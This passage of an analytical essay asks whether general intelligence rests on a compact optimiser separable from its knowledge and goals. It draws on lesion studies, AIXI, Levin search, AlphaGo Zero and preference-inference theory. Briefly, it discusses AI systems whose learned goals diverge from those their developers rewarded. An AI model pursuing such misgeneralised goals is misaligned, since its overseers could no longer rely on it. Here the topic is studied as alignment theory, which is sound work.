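Here $x_i$ is a person's score on test $i$, $\lambda_i$ is the correlation between that test and $g$, and $e_i$ is everything else that affects the score. If the scores are standardised and the $e_i$ are unrelated, the correlation between tests $i$ and $j$ is $\lambda_i\lambda_j$. A $\lambda$ of 0.88 for French and 0.76 for English would give the correlation of 0.67 that Spearman found. Researchers have found the same pattern many times since. *Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026) reports that $g$ can account for nearly half of the variation between people across diverse tests.

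Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, explained in 1916 why $g$ need not be the output of a single mechanism. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws equally on a random 50 of them. Two tests will then share 25 abilities on average, so the correlation between them will be about 25/50, or 0.5. A statistician would find a general factor that accounted for about half of the variation in the scores, much as in real data, even though this mind has no general ability.

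*Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences* offers a modern version of this idea. Its brain scans showed that each task produces its own pattern of activity across several networks, and that people whose patterns were easier to tell apart tended to do better across the tasks. In this account, general ability reflects how well a brain sets up many different network configurations. Some regions take part in far more of these than others, so the truth could lie between a single mechanism and Thomson's hundred.

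Proponents of a simple core have themselves pointed out another reason not to rely on $g$. The factor measures differences between people, whereas they want to explain the difference between people and chimpanzees. A core that all healthy people had to the same degree would not show up in $g$, just as having an engine explains none of the differences in lap times between cars in a race. *Binet's Error* makes a similar distinction within our own species, arguing that children become more intelligent through different mechanisms from those that make one person score higher than another. The same caution applies to the general factor that researchers find among AI models.

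### The multiple-demand network

Brain scans show a set of regions that become more active when a task gets harder, whether it involves remembering locations, switching between rules or solving an unfamiliar puzzle. The neuroscientist John Duncan and his colleagues call it the *multiple-demand network*. Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020) mapped it in detail in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*. *Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network* describes how they used scans of 449 people performing three kinds of demanding task. The shared activity was strongest in 10 of the 180 regions in each hemisphere, spread over the frontal and parietal lobes and a deeper area called the insula, and weaker in 17 more.

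In Duncan's theory, these regions break a task into steps, keep track of its goals and bring together the information each step needs. If that is right, the network is the closest thing in the brain to a core optimiser. However, scans show only which regions are active during a task. To find out whether reasoning depends on them, researchers study people who have lost part of the network to a stroke, tumour or other injury.

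*Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage* (Woolgar, Parr and colleagues, 2010) examined 80 patients with damage to limited areas of the cortex. It measured their *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge. Damage to the multiple-demand regions predicted a loss of this ability, while damage elsewhere did not.

Parts of the network lie next to regions that process language, so the effects of an injury could be attributed to the wrong one. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, therefore went back to the same 80 patients. They mapped the network using scans of 63 healthy people remembering locations on a grid, and the language system using scans of 220 reading sentences or lists of made-up words. For every point in a patient's injury,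 they looked up the proportion of healthy people in whom that point belonged to each system, then added up these proportions over the whole injury. They also estimated how far each patient's scores on two puzzle tests had fallen, using the patient's age and a reading test to predict their scores before the injury.

More damage to the multiple-demand network went with a larger loss of fluid intelligence (r = −0.304), while damage to the language system had almost no correlation with it (r = 0.043). When patients had to list words beginning with a given letter, language-system damage predicted poorer performance (r = −0.275) and multiple-demand damage did not.

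This double pattern is good evidence that solving new puzzles and producing words rely on partly different tissue. But a correlation of −0.304 means that the measure of multiple-demand damage accounts for only about 9% of the variation in how much patients lost. The study also left out people with obvious language impairments, and it isn't an independent replication because it used the same patients as the 2010 study.

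A larger study, by contrast, found that neither the presence nor the extent of multiple-demand damage made a detectable difference among the 176 patients with usable scans. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) gave 12 problems from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence, to 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and 165 healthy people. The healthy group solved 8.67 problems on average, patients with left frontal damage 7.71, and patients with right frontal damage 6.49. Patients with damage outside the frontal lobes did not differ reliably from the healthy group. Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, also link reasoning to the right frontal lobe.

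The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Only 23 of the 176 patients had no multiple-demand damage, so comparing them with the rest is weak evidence. Cipolotti and colleagues also measured the share of each injury that fell inside the network, while Woolgar and colleagues measured the amount of network tissue damaged. By the first measure, a 5 cm³ injury entirely inside the network would score 100%, while a 50 cm³ injury with 20 cm³ inside would score 40%, even though it destroyed four times as much of the network. When Cipolotti and colleagues analysed parts of the network separately, damage to one part on the right side did predict lower scores.

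Studies of general intelligence, rather than fluid intelligence alone, add to the disagreement. In *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, Gläscher, Rudrauf and colleagues (2010) studied 241 patients and tied $g$ to a limited set of frontal and parietal regions and the fibres that connect them. Sozer and colleagues gave 473 patients up to 23 tests each and linked $g$ mainly to the left hemisphere, including its connecting fibres and an area towards the back where three lobes meet. They used roughly as many visual tests as verbal ones, so an excess of verbal tests can't easily explain the result, but they did not claim to know the cause.

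The lesion studies show that some kinds of damage harm general problem-solving much more than others, but they don't agree on a location. The importance of connecting fibres suggests that the ability depends on communication between regions as well as on the regions themselves. *Beyond one-to-one mappings*, a 2026 study of 252 patients with brain tumours, argues that matching one place to one deficit oversimplifies the effects of damage.

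It is also unclear how well these tests measure planning in ordinary life. Since the early 1990s, neuropsychologists have known of patients who pass standard tests but struggle with lifelike tasks that require them to organise several things at once. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, describe earlier findings in which loss of fluid intelligence predicted failures on several standard tests but not on a more lifelike one. A core optimiser ought to matter at least as much for everyday tasks, such as running errands, as for test puzzles.

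### Could culture or specialised modules explain human generality?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that our achievements owe more to culture accumulated over generations than to individual brainpower. One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Some Amazonian communities scrape, grate, wash and boil it, and leave it to stand for days. Badly prepared manioc can poison people over years, so a single cook could hardly discover by experiment which steps matter. People copy the whole procedure from their elders, which gives them a good heuristic without having to search for it.

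Henrich also describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the local people but lacked their knowledge. He cites experiments in which toddlers did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from a demonstration.

Ruthenis's reply to his critic, that culture would be impossible without a core, also applies here. Chimpanzees raised in human homes are surrounded by human culture but don't learn engineering. Someone also has to come up with the new ideas that culture passes on.

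These replies show that human brains must differ from chimpanzee brains in some relevant way, but the difference could lie more in copying and talking to one another than in planning. Culture, unlike an innate core alone, also explains how our species could live without farming for most of its history, then go from the first crops to the Moon in about 12,000 years, with much the same brains throughout.

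Another rival explanation is that the mind is a collection of specialised modules. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that natural selection built many separate mechanisms for recurring problems, such as recognising faces or catching cheats. This would explain why children find walking easier than calculus, although calculus is much easier than walking for a computer. Proponents of a core accept that we have specialised abilities, but argue that no module evolved for rocketry, so something must put existing modules to new uses.

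That something could be one planning mechanism, or it could be a combination of language, a larger memory and several better ways of learning. In a cautious version of their claim, the proponents say that humans gained an unknown number of new algorithms, improvements to old ones and other resources, including a bigger brain. That is plausible, but the list could be long, in which case it would hardly be a simple core.

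### Does human evolution resemble AI training?

Yudkowsky and others use human evolution to predict what will happen to an AI system's goals as well as its abilities. Natural selection favoured traits that led to more descendants, but it produced people who have a wide range of abilities and use contraception. On this reading, our abilities still work in the modern world, but we do not pursue the objective that shaped them. If AI training works the same way, we should expect capable systems whose goals differ from the ones developers rewarded.

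Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who studies how values form, thinks the comparison between natural selection and gradient descent is mistaken. He distinguishes three levels in any learning system. The top level, which is the genome in humans and the training code in AI, sets up the learning process. The middle level stores what the system has learned, in the connections between neurons or in a network's parameters. The bottom level is the momentary activity that applies this learning to the current situation. Natural selection works on the top level, while gradient descent works on the middle one.

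Each generation starts afresh with a similar learning process and different experiences, so a person alive today is not an ancient human moved to a new environment. Pope therefore thinks the differences between ancient and modern people provide little evidence about how one trained AI system will behave when its circumstances change. He adds that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have made them value it, whereas an AI system will have concepts of human values during training.

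Pope gives the example of ice cream. Our genes build circuits that treat sugar and fat as rewarding. When someone eats ice cream, these circuits respond and the person becomes keener to find more. The liking comes from ordinary learning by reward within one lifetime. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI system for bad actions, though he admits this is hard when they don't know exactly what their methods reward.

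Defenders of the analogy reply that although gradient descent changes a network's parameters directly, a wrong goal can still survive it, as in the example of the red doors. Pope's distinction is also weaker against Byrnes's argument, because Byrnes expects brain-like AI to keep learning after release, in conditions its developers had not chosen, much as each human generation does.

Yudkowsky also argues that natural selection had an advantage over gradient descent, because it had to pass its results through a narrower information bottleneck and so found simpler solutions. Pope replies that natural selection optimises a learning process while gradient descent optimises a trained system, and that gradient descent is also strongly biased towards simplicity. But if Yudkowsky is right about the bottleneck, the inference from brains to AI is weaker. A brain has to grow from at most 775 megabytes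 of instructions, whereas gradient descent doesn't have to compress a 200-gigabyte network that far, so the network could store far more specialised machinery.

Pope thinks that powerful thinking mostly comes from simple learning processes applied to complex data. He notes that the transformer, a network design invented for language, also learned to recognise images and process sound with almost no changes. He and Byrnes can therefore agree that the brain has a fairly simple and general learning process. Pope objects instead to the idea that human evolution shows a trained mind's abilities breaking away from its goals.

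### Which separations does the human case support?

The best evidence is for a core that is separate from knowledge. People with frontal damage can keep much of their knowledge but struggle with new problems, and some people with severe language loss can still think in complex ways. This supports the claim that a partly distinct system handles unfamiliar problems, but it doesn't show that the system would be much use alone. *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network* describes the network as a leading candidate for combining information from the senses, memory and other systems, so it would have little to do without them. Tests of fluid intelligence are also designed to minimise the need for knowledge, while surgeons and engineers depend on it constantly.

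The evidence from human goals depends on the kind of goal. People can take on a temporary goal at somebody's request, such as playing white in one chess game and black in the next, and apply the same skill to either. Such goals behave as though they were separate from the skill and could be swapped, but deeper values do not. Yudkowsky has used the example of an AI system whose task is to copy a strawberry exactly, down to its cells. Pope observes that no upbringing could produce a person who cared only about that. Humans acquire many values together, through the same experiences that teach them skills, and nobody knows how to replace an adult's values without changing anything else.

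There is less evidence about restraints, and it is mixed. Cipolotti and colleagues also asked patients to complete a sentence with a word that made no sense there, which requires suppressing the obvious one. Patients with frontal damage did much worse than everyone else. The researchers treat this skill as distinct from fluid intelligence, but they mapped failures on both tests to two of the same areas in the right frontal lobe. Suppressing a word is very different from refusing to do harm, but even this restraint has no obvious location of its own.

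The human brain gives the strongest evidence that general intelligence can be separated from its training if "training" means natural selection. A learning process that evolved among foragers can master number theory and rocket design, so it is portable in the sense that matters to Byrnes. What a person has learned is less portable, since a number theorist who wants to design rockets needs years of further study, even with a brain that is good at learning.

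## Can a short program be generally intelligent?

The human genome limits the instructions for growing a brain to about 775 megabytes. Mathematicians have described general problem-solvers that are far shorter. One is an equation that fits on a line, and others would take a few pages of code. In theory they can handle an enormous range of problems, but nobody can use them because they need impossible amounts of computing time.

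### An equation for ideal action

The best known is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. It interacts with its environment for $m$ turns. On turn $k$ it takes an action $a_k$, then receives an observation and a reward $r_k$, which is a number. The symbol $e_k$ stands for the observation and reward together. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a rule for choosing the action, which in slightly shorter notation is:

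$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m}r_i\Big)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- $q$ is a program that might describe the agent's environment. It takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. $U$ is a *universal machine*, a computer that can run any program, and the subscript $1{:}m$ means "from turn 1 to turn $m$". The condition under the last sum keeps only programs that reproduce everything the agent has experienced so far, along with the particular future it is considering.
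- $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler descriptions of the environment count for more. The length of the shortest program that produces something is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the formal measure of how compact it can be.
- The sum in brackets is the total reward from the current turn to the last.
- Each sum over an $e$ averages over what might happen, and each $\max$ picks the best action. They alternate because the agent will see the result of one action before it chooses the next.
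- $\arg\max$ returns the best action rather than its score.

Suppose the agent has one turn left and two buttons, and only two programs fit its experience. In a 10-bit program, the left button pays £1 and the right one pays nothing. In a 12-bit program, the left button pays nothing and the right one pays £3. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the agent gives it a probability of 80%. The left button is then worth 80p on average and the right one 60p, so the agent presses left. If it had pressed left on an earlier turn and received nothing, the 10-bit program would have been ruled out, and the agent would now press right. AIXI does all its learning by discarding programs that don't fit its experience.

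*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal only on average. No agent can expect a higher average reward across all the environments a computer could simulate, with simpler ones given more weight. A specialist may still do better in any one environment.

The equation has the separate parts that proponents of a core optimiser describe. The last sum is a world model, the rewards are the goal, and the alternating sums and maximums are a search. One could replace the rewards with another score and leave the rest unchanged. The equation also contains no facts about our world. Hutter notes that a robot controlled by AIXI would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery.

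But the equation only defines the best action, and no computer can calculate it exactly. Doing so would require knowing which programs reproduce the agent's history. Some programs run for ever without producing their next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can identify all of them. At best, a computer could get closer to AIXI's choice by running more programs for longer, without knowing when its answer was final. The planning would also take far too long. With ten possible actions and ten possible responses per turn, looking 20 turns ahead means considering $100^{20}$, or $10^{40}$, sequences.

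Researchers have built rough approximations. Hutter reports that one of them learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and simplified poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. But Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, write that practical versions that scale up remain elusive, and that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

### Does the ideal agent have to search?

Recent theory suggests that an ideal agent doesn't have to search through possible futures, as AIXI does. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent called AIQI that neither simulates its environment nor plans ahead. It predicts how much future reward will follow each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random choices that let it explore. They prove that its performance eventually comes as close as one likes to the best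 possible, provided its initial hypotheses include the truth about its own future rewards.

AIQI is an optimiser because it compares its options, but it does this just by picking the largest of a few numbers. The rest of what it does is prediction. If something like AIQI were the right model of general intelligence, a core optimiser would be easy to isolate but of little use.

The design also affects whether the agent could take on a new goal. AIXI predicts what will happen, so it could use the same predictions to pursue something else. AIQI predicts only its own rewards, so if its designers started rewarding different things, its old predictions would be wrong and it would have to learn new ones. Two agents can therefore both be optimal in theory even if only one keeps its knowledge separate from its goal.

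### Running every program at once

Unlike AIXI, *Levin search* can run on a computer. Leonid Levin published it in 1973 (Chedid, 2017, *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*). It works on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the prime factors of a large number, since you can check proposed factors by multiplying them together. Levin search runs every possible program side by side, checks each output, and stops at the first correct answer, so it needs no built-in method for finding factors.

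Shorter programs get more time. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains that a program $\ell$ bits long receives a share $2^{-\ell}$ of the running time. If that program would solve the problem in time $t$ by itself, including the time to check its answer, Levin search solves it in at most

$$2^{\ell}\times t.$$

If the shortest good solution is 100 bits long, about twelve characters of text, Levin search gives it $2^{-100}$ of the running time, a slowdown of about $1.3\times10^{30}$. A program that would finish in a microsecond could take $4\times10^{16}$ years, nearly three million times the age of the universe. The maze-solving program in the first section was roughly 2,400 bits long, so finding it this way would mean a slowdown of around $10^{722}$.

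Computer scientists nevertheless regard Levin search as optimal in how its running time grows with the size of the problem. The slowdown depends on the length of the solution program, not on the size of the problem, so it is the same for a number with ten digits as for one with ten million. Analyses of growth ignore constant factors like this, even one as large as $10^{30}$.

Hutter found a way to replace that factor with 5. His algorithm takes a formal description of a problem and divides its time among three activities:

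1. It spends 10% of its time going through all possible mathematical proofs, looking for one which shows that some program solves the problem within some time limit.
2. It spends another 10% calculating those time limits for the case at hand, to see which of the proven programs is fastest.
3. It spends the remaining 80% running the fastest program found so far, restarting with a longer allowance each time.

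This works even for problems whose answers can't be checked quickly. The usual method for multiplying two $n\times n$ tables of numbers takes about $2n^3$ steps, and mathematicians know methods whose running time grows more slowly. If an even faster method exists and its correctness and speed can be proved, Hutter's algorithm will find it and, for large enough tables, take at most about five times as long.

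However, the tables would have to be enormous. The algorithm also needs time to find the proof. This time is the same for every input, but it doubles with each extra bit in the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, it is nearly $10^{303}$ steps, not counting the work of checking each proof. Hutter admits that the bounds on constants like this one are tremendous, and that his theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems. For example, nobody has formally specified what it means to run a hospital well, so nobody can prove that a program does it.

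One consequence of his theorem supports a compact core less strongly than it seems to. The fastest program for a task is also among the shortest programs that provably do it, because a longer program can save only a fixed number of steps. But when that number is $10^{303}$, only the longer program is usable.

Hutter applied the same approach to AIXI to produce a computable agent that outperforms every other agent limited to running time $t$ and size $\ell$. This agent needs computing time on the order of $t\times2^{\ell}$, so raising the size limit by one byte multiplies this time by 256.

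### Why doesn't "no free lunch" rule out general intelligence?

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves that if an algorithm does better than average on one class of problems, it must do worse than average on another. This might seem to show that no optimiser can be general.

Suppose each of three boxes may contain a coin, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. Anyone looking for a coin will find one in the first box they open in four of the eight arrangements, by the second box in six, and by the third in seven. No method of choosing which box to open next improves these odds, because seeing what is in one box gives no information about the boxes that are still closed.

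Real problems are different because knowing one part of them usually helps predict the rest. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain that when every problem in a set is equally likely, all algorithms tie if and only if shuffling the scores among the options always produces another problem in the set. A hiker looking for the highest point in a region can do well by walking uphill, because high ground tends to be next to high ground. Shuffling all the heights on the map would produce isolated spikes unlike any landscape on Earth. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the problems people care about are unlikely to meet the shuffling condition.

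We can also express the difference in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. Most strings of bits have no pattern that allows a shorter description. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are too few short programs to produce more of them. But real data are full of patterns. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns, and so suit the real world. They found that network designs intended for images could compress data from apparently unrelated fields, and that language models assigned higher probability to simple sequences even before training.

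The theorems therefore allow for general intelligence, but they show that an optimiser has to assume something about its world. A preference for simplicity is one such assumption, and it takes very little space to write down. It may not be enough by itself, because a preference that suits the world in general may be too weak for the optimiser to solve a particular problem in a reasonable time.

### Must a powerful predictor be complex?

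Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a more direct limit in 2006. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and try to predict each next digit. A program has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, and it can use unlimited time, memory and data.

For any predictor, the proof constructs a binary sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts from the previous digits. For example, if the predictor starts with 0 and then always repeats the last digit, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on, and every prediction is wrong. The program that generates this sequence runs the predictor and reverses its outputs, so it is only slightly longer than the predictor. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence about as complex as itself. This means a predictor that can learn all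 sequences with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to $n$ bits must itself contain roughly $n$ bits or more.

Legg concludes that no computable theory of prediction can be both elegant and extremely general. He extends this to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards. He also proves that above a certain complexity, probably on the order of 1,000 bits, mathematicians cannot prove that a given predictor is this powerful, even when it is. He therefore expects research on very general predictors to become mainly experimental.

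This objection to a compact core is weaker than it first appears. A one-megabyte program contains about 8 million bits, and the theorem does not rule out a program of that size learning every sequence with a complexity of up to nearly 8 million bits. Most people would call a one-megabyte general intelligence compact.

Legg also shows that his hard sequences are very slow to compute. If some program can produce the first $n$ digits of a sequence in fewer than $2^n$ steps for every large enough $n$, then a short, fixed predictor can learn the sequence. After seeing $n$ digits, this predictor runs every program up to $n$ bits long for $2^{n+1}$ steps and follows the first one whose output matches. It could learn every sequence we are likely to meet, because the ones it cannot learn are impractical to generate. But after only 100 digits, it would need about $6\times10^{60}$ steps to make its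 next prediction.

### The assumption hidden in AIXI

AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs, but a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A task that needs one instruction in one language may need a page in another. For pure prediction, this hardly matters in the long run. For any two languages, a program of fixed length can translate between them, so the choice of language adds only a limited number of mistakes.

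An agent that acts has a worse problem, because its actions determine what it sees. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how a badly chosen language can ruin AIXI. They pick an arbitrary way of behaving and construct a language that gives a lot of weight to one environment. That environment looks normal as long as the agent behaves in the chosen way, but if the agent ever deviates, it receives no reward from then on.

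Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and the agent always expects an average reward above 0.1 from the chosen behaviour. In Leike and Hutter's construction, the agent can start out about 91% sure that disobedience leads to permanent punishment. It then expects at most about 0.09 from disobeying, so it obeys. It therefore never finds out that there is no punishment, and its belief stays at 91% however much it experiences. In a game that rewards correct guesses of digits, AIXI could end up guessing right only a third of the time, while tossing a coin would be right half the time.

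Leike and Hutter consider such languages unnatural, but nobody has found a good way to exclude them. Requiring a language to translate easily into an ordinary one would not rule out the bad language in the example above, where an ordinary program needs only about four extra bits to run.

The result also affects attempts to define intelligence by AIXI's standard. Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. Leike and Hutter prove that if simplicity is measured in a suitably chosen programming language, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents across many environments but rejects Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, as a reason for giving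 simpler environments more weight.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that a bad choice of starting weights can stop AIXI from ever learning to act well. An agent can overcome this by sometimes exploring for the sake of it, but Leike and Hutter point out that one such agent would have to try things it knew were very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers could instead collect as much varied data as possible and train a predictor on it. That would probably give the agent sensible expectations, but only by adding knowledge, so the agent could no longer be written in one line.

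### How much does search add in Go?

Working systems get round these costs by combining a short search routine with a great deal of learned knowledge. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, is a good place to study the combination because its designers wrote the search themselves and could switch it off. (Whether a network can develop a search that nobody built into it is a separate question.)

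AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search routine uses the probabilities to decide which continuations to explore, and the estimates to judge the positions they lead to. The program then plays the move that the search explored most. It trained by playing millions of games against itself. After each game, it adjusted the network to predict the winner and the moves that the search had chosen.

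Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, measured playing strength in Elo points, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The full program reached 5,185. The network alone, always playing the move it rated most probable, reached 3,055. The gap of 2,130 points corresponds under the Elo formula to odds of around 200,000 to 1 in the full program's favour, although nobody could confirm such odds by playing.

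Switching off the search therefore makes the program far weaker, but the network alone still plays well without looking even one move ahead. Its strength is close to that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil in 2015, which used search and had a rating of 3,144.

The search would lose even more without the network. In training, the program typically examined 1,600 continuations before each move. An empty Go board has 361 places for the first stone and 360 for the second, or 129,960 possible two-move openings, so an unguided search could try only about 1% of them. If the network narrows each turn to three serious candidates, there are only 729 possible six-move sequences, and 1,600 continuations are enough to cover them all.

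Older programs give a rough idea of how well search could play with only hand-written knowledge of Go. In their paper on the first AlphaGo, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) gave one of the strongest, Crazy Stone, an Elo rating of about 1,900, more than 1,100 points below AlphaGo Zero's network alone. A search with no knowledge of Go beyond the rules would have done worse still.

The network's skill depends on the search. The network became good by learning to predict the search's decisions, so it is partly a record of what millions of earlier searches found. Training turned slow search into fast heuristics, which then made the next round of searches better.

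The search routine, which acts as the optimiser, was also easy to move to new games. DeepMind used nearly the same one in AlphaZero for chess and shogi, but it had to train a new network for each game to supply the knowledge that made the program strong.

### LeCun's modular design

AlphaGo Zero's programmers also gave it the rules of Go, so it could compute exactly what position each move would lead to. Few real-world systems have this advantage. An agent that cooks or drives, for example, has to learn how its environment behaves.

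Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a design for such agents in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). It has six modules, including a world model, a *cost module* and an *actor*. The cost module scores how bad each outcome predicted by the world model would be, using some fixed drives and a trainable part that anticipates future costs. The actor proposes a series of actions and adjusts them to minimise the predicted cost. The design builds in clean goal-directedness by putting the goal in one module and the search in another.

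LeCun does not expect an agent to plan every action. Once it has worked out how to perform a task, it can train a policy to produce the same actions directly, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its search. So even an agent with separate modules would accumulate heuristics that mix its goals with its skills.

The published systems cover only parts of the design, mainly the world model and the planning. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a world model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on 62 hours of robot arm recordings. They gave the arm each goal as a picture of the desired result. A simple planner tried many possible movements in the world model, kept those whose predicted results looked most like the picture, and repeated the process. The arm succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up and move unfamiliar objects in laboratories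 not in the training data. The planner took about 16 seconds to plan each movement.

This is an example of a small optimiser with a replaceable goal, though only for simple tasks with a robot arm. Nearly everything the system had learned was in the world model. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to develop world models further. Genewein and colleagues (2026) describe general agents based on world models as a very active area of research. They also say it is an open question how far today's language models learn to make decisions implicitly, without a built-in planner.

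### What does compactness cost?

In Levin search, knowledge that shortens the missing program by one bit halves the time needed to find it. Suppose a library of useful procedures shortens a solution from 100 bits to 20, just enough to specify which procedures to combine. The slowdown factor falls from $1.3\times10^{30}$ to about a million. If the solution itself runs in a microsecond, Levin search will find it in about a second instead of $4\times10^{16}$ years.

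But the library takes up space, and producing it takes work. A programmer might write it, or earlier searches might fill it, as they did in AlphaGo Zero's training. A system can therefore be short, fast or free of built-in knowledge, but on hard problems it can't be all three. AIXI and Levin search are short and have almost no built-in knowledge, so they are too slow to be practical. A trained network answers quickly because its parameters hold the results of a long training run that used a lot of computation. Small language models that look facts up instead of storing them are an attempt at a better compromise.

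*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay on the writer Gwern's website, reaches a similar view from experience with large networks. It describes intelligence as enough computing power applied to a search over programs, where the best solution is relatively long. If that is right, a short search procedure can find a long program. This fits Byrnes's idea of a simple learning algorithm better than it fits Ruthenis's idea of a simple component inside the finished system.

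The mathematics therefore supports the premise that good thinking has a short description, but it is evidence against the short part accounting for most of what a capable system can do. Removing such a system's knowledge might leave the optimiser intact but too slow to solve even one hard problem in any practical amount of time.

Giving the system a new goal need not be so destructive, because some knowledge is useful whatever the goal. A player who wanted to lose at Go could still use the rules to work out where each move led. But AlphaGo Zero's network assigns higher probabilities to moves that help to win, and estimates who will win when both players are trying to. Much of that would mislead a player trying to lose, even though the search routine would work as before.

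## Can an optimiser and its goal be identified from behaviour?

AlphaGo Zero's designers knew which part of their program searched and what its objective was because they wrote the search and chose the objective. Nobody designs the inner workings of a trained network this way, so one obvious approach is to infer the system's goal from its behaviour. Mathematical results suggest that behaviour can reveal a great deal about a system's knowledge, but much less about whether it is optimising or what its goal is.

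### Three reasons to go left

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how an AI system might learn what people want by watching them. They describe a person using a reward function and a planner. The *reward function* $R$ gives a number for how good each action is in each situation. The *planner* $p$ turns those numbers into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's policy $\pi$:

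$$p(R)=\pi.$$

The observer knows the policy completely and has to work out the planner and the reward function. A core optimiser would be a planner that gets good results whatever reward function it is given.

Suppose an agent can go left or right, and always goes left. It could be a maximiser that likes left, a minimiser that dislikes left but always picks the option it likes least, or a fixed rule with no preference.

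| Agent | Reward for left | Reward for right | How it chooses | Choice if left becomes 0 and right 1 | Choice if left becomes 0 and right −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | Highest reward | Right | Left |
| Minimiser | −1 | 0 | Lowest reward | Left | Right |
| Fixed rule | 0 | 0 | Left, whatever the rewards | Left | Left |

With their original rewards, all three behave identically however long they are observed. Putting the agent in new situations doesn't help, because an observer can explain its choices there in the same three ways. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy. Their one-line proof is that for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and follows the policy.

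If an observer could assume that the agent always chose optimally, watching it in enough different environments would reveal its preferences. But people make systematic mistakes, and an observer who allows for mistakes can't tell from behaviour how many there are. A man who loses at chess to his daughter may want to win but play badly, or he may be losing on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a wrong guess can have serious consequences. Whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, under some reward function that fits the evidence the result would fall short of the best achievable by at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would.

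The last two columns of the table show how to tell the three agents apart. Two changes to the rewards are enough, but making them requires finding the rewards inside the agent. Watching the agent doesn't reveal where its rewards are, or whether it has any.

### Why doesn't simplicity settle the question?

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do, would not rule out a minimiser whose reward function penalises going left, even though it seems needlessly elaborate. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. Applying a planner to its reward function gives the policy, so no planner-reward pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. The three explanations in the table need only the policy and a few extra instructions, such as "give a reward of 1 to whatever the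 policy does". They are therefore about as short as any explanation can be, even when the agent is a person.

Suppose the shortest description of someone's behaviour takes a million bits, and each of the three odd explanations adds 100. A sensible explanation has to produce the same behaviour and also specify which actions were mistakes. If that adds 1,000 bits, an observer who halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit would favour each odd explanation over the sensible one by a factor of $2^{900}$.

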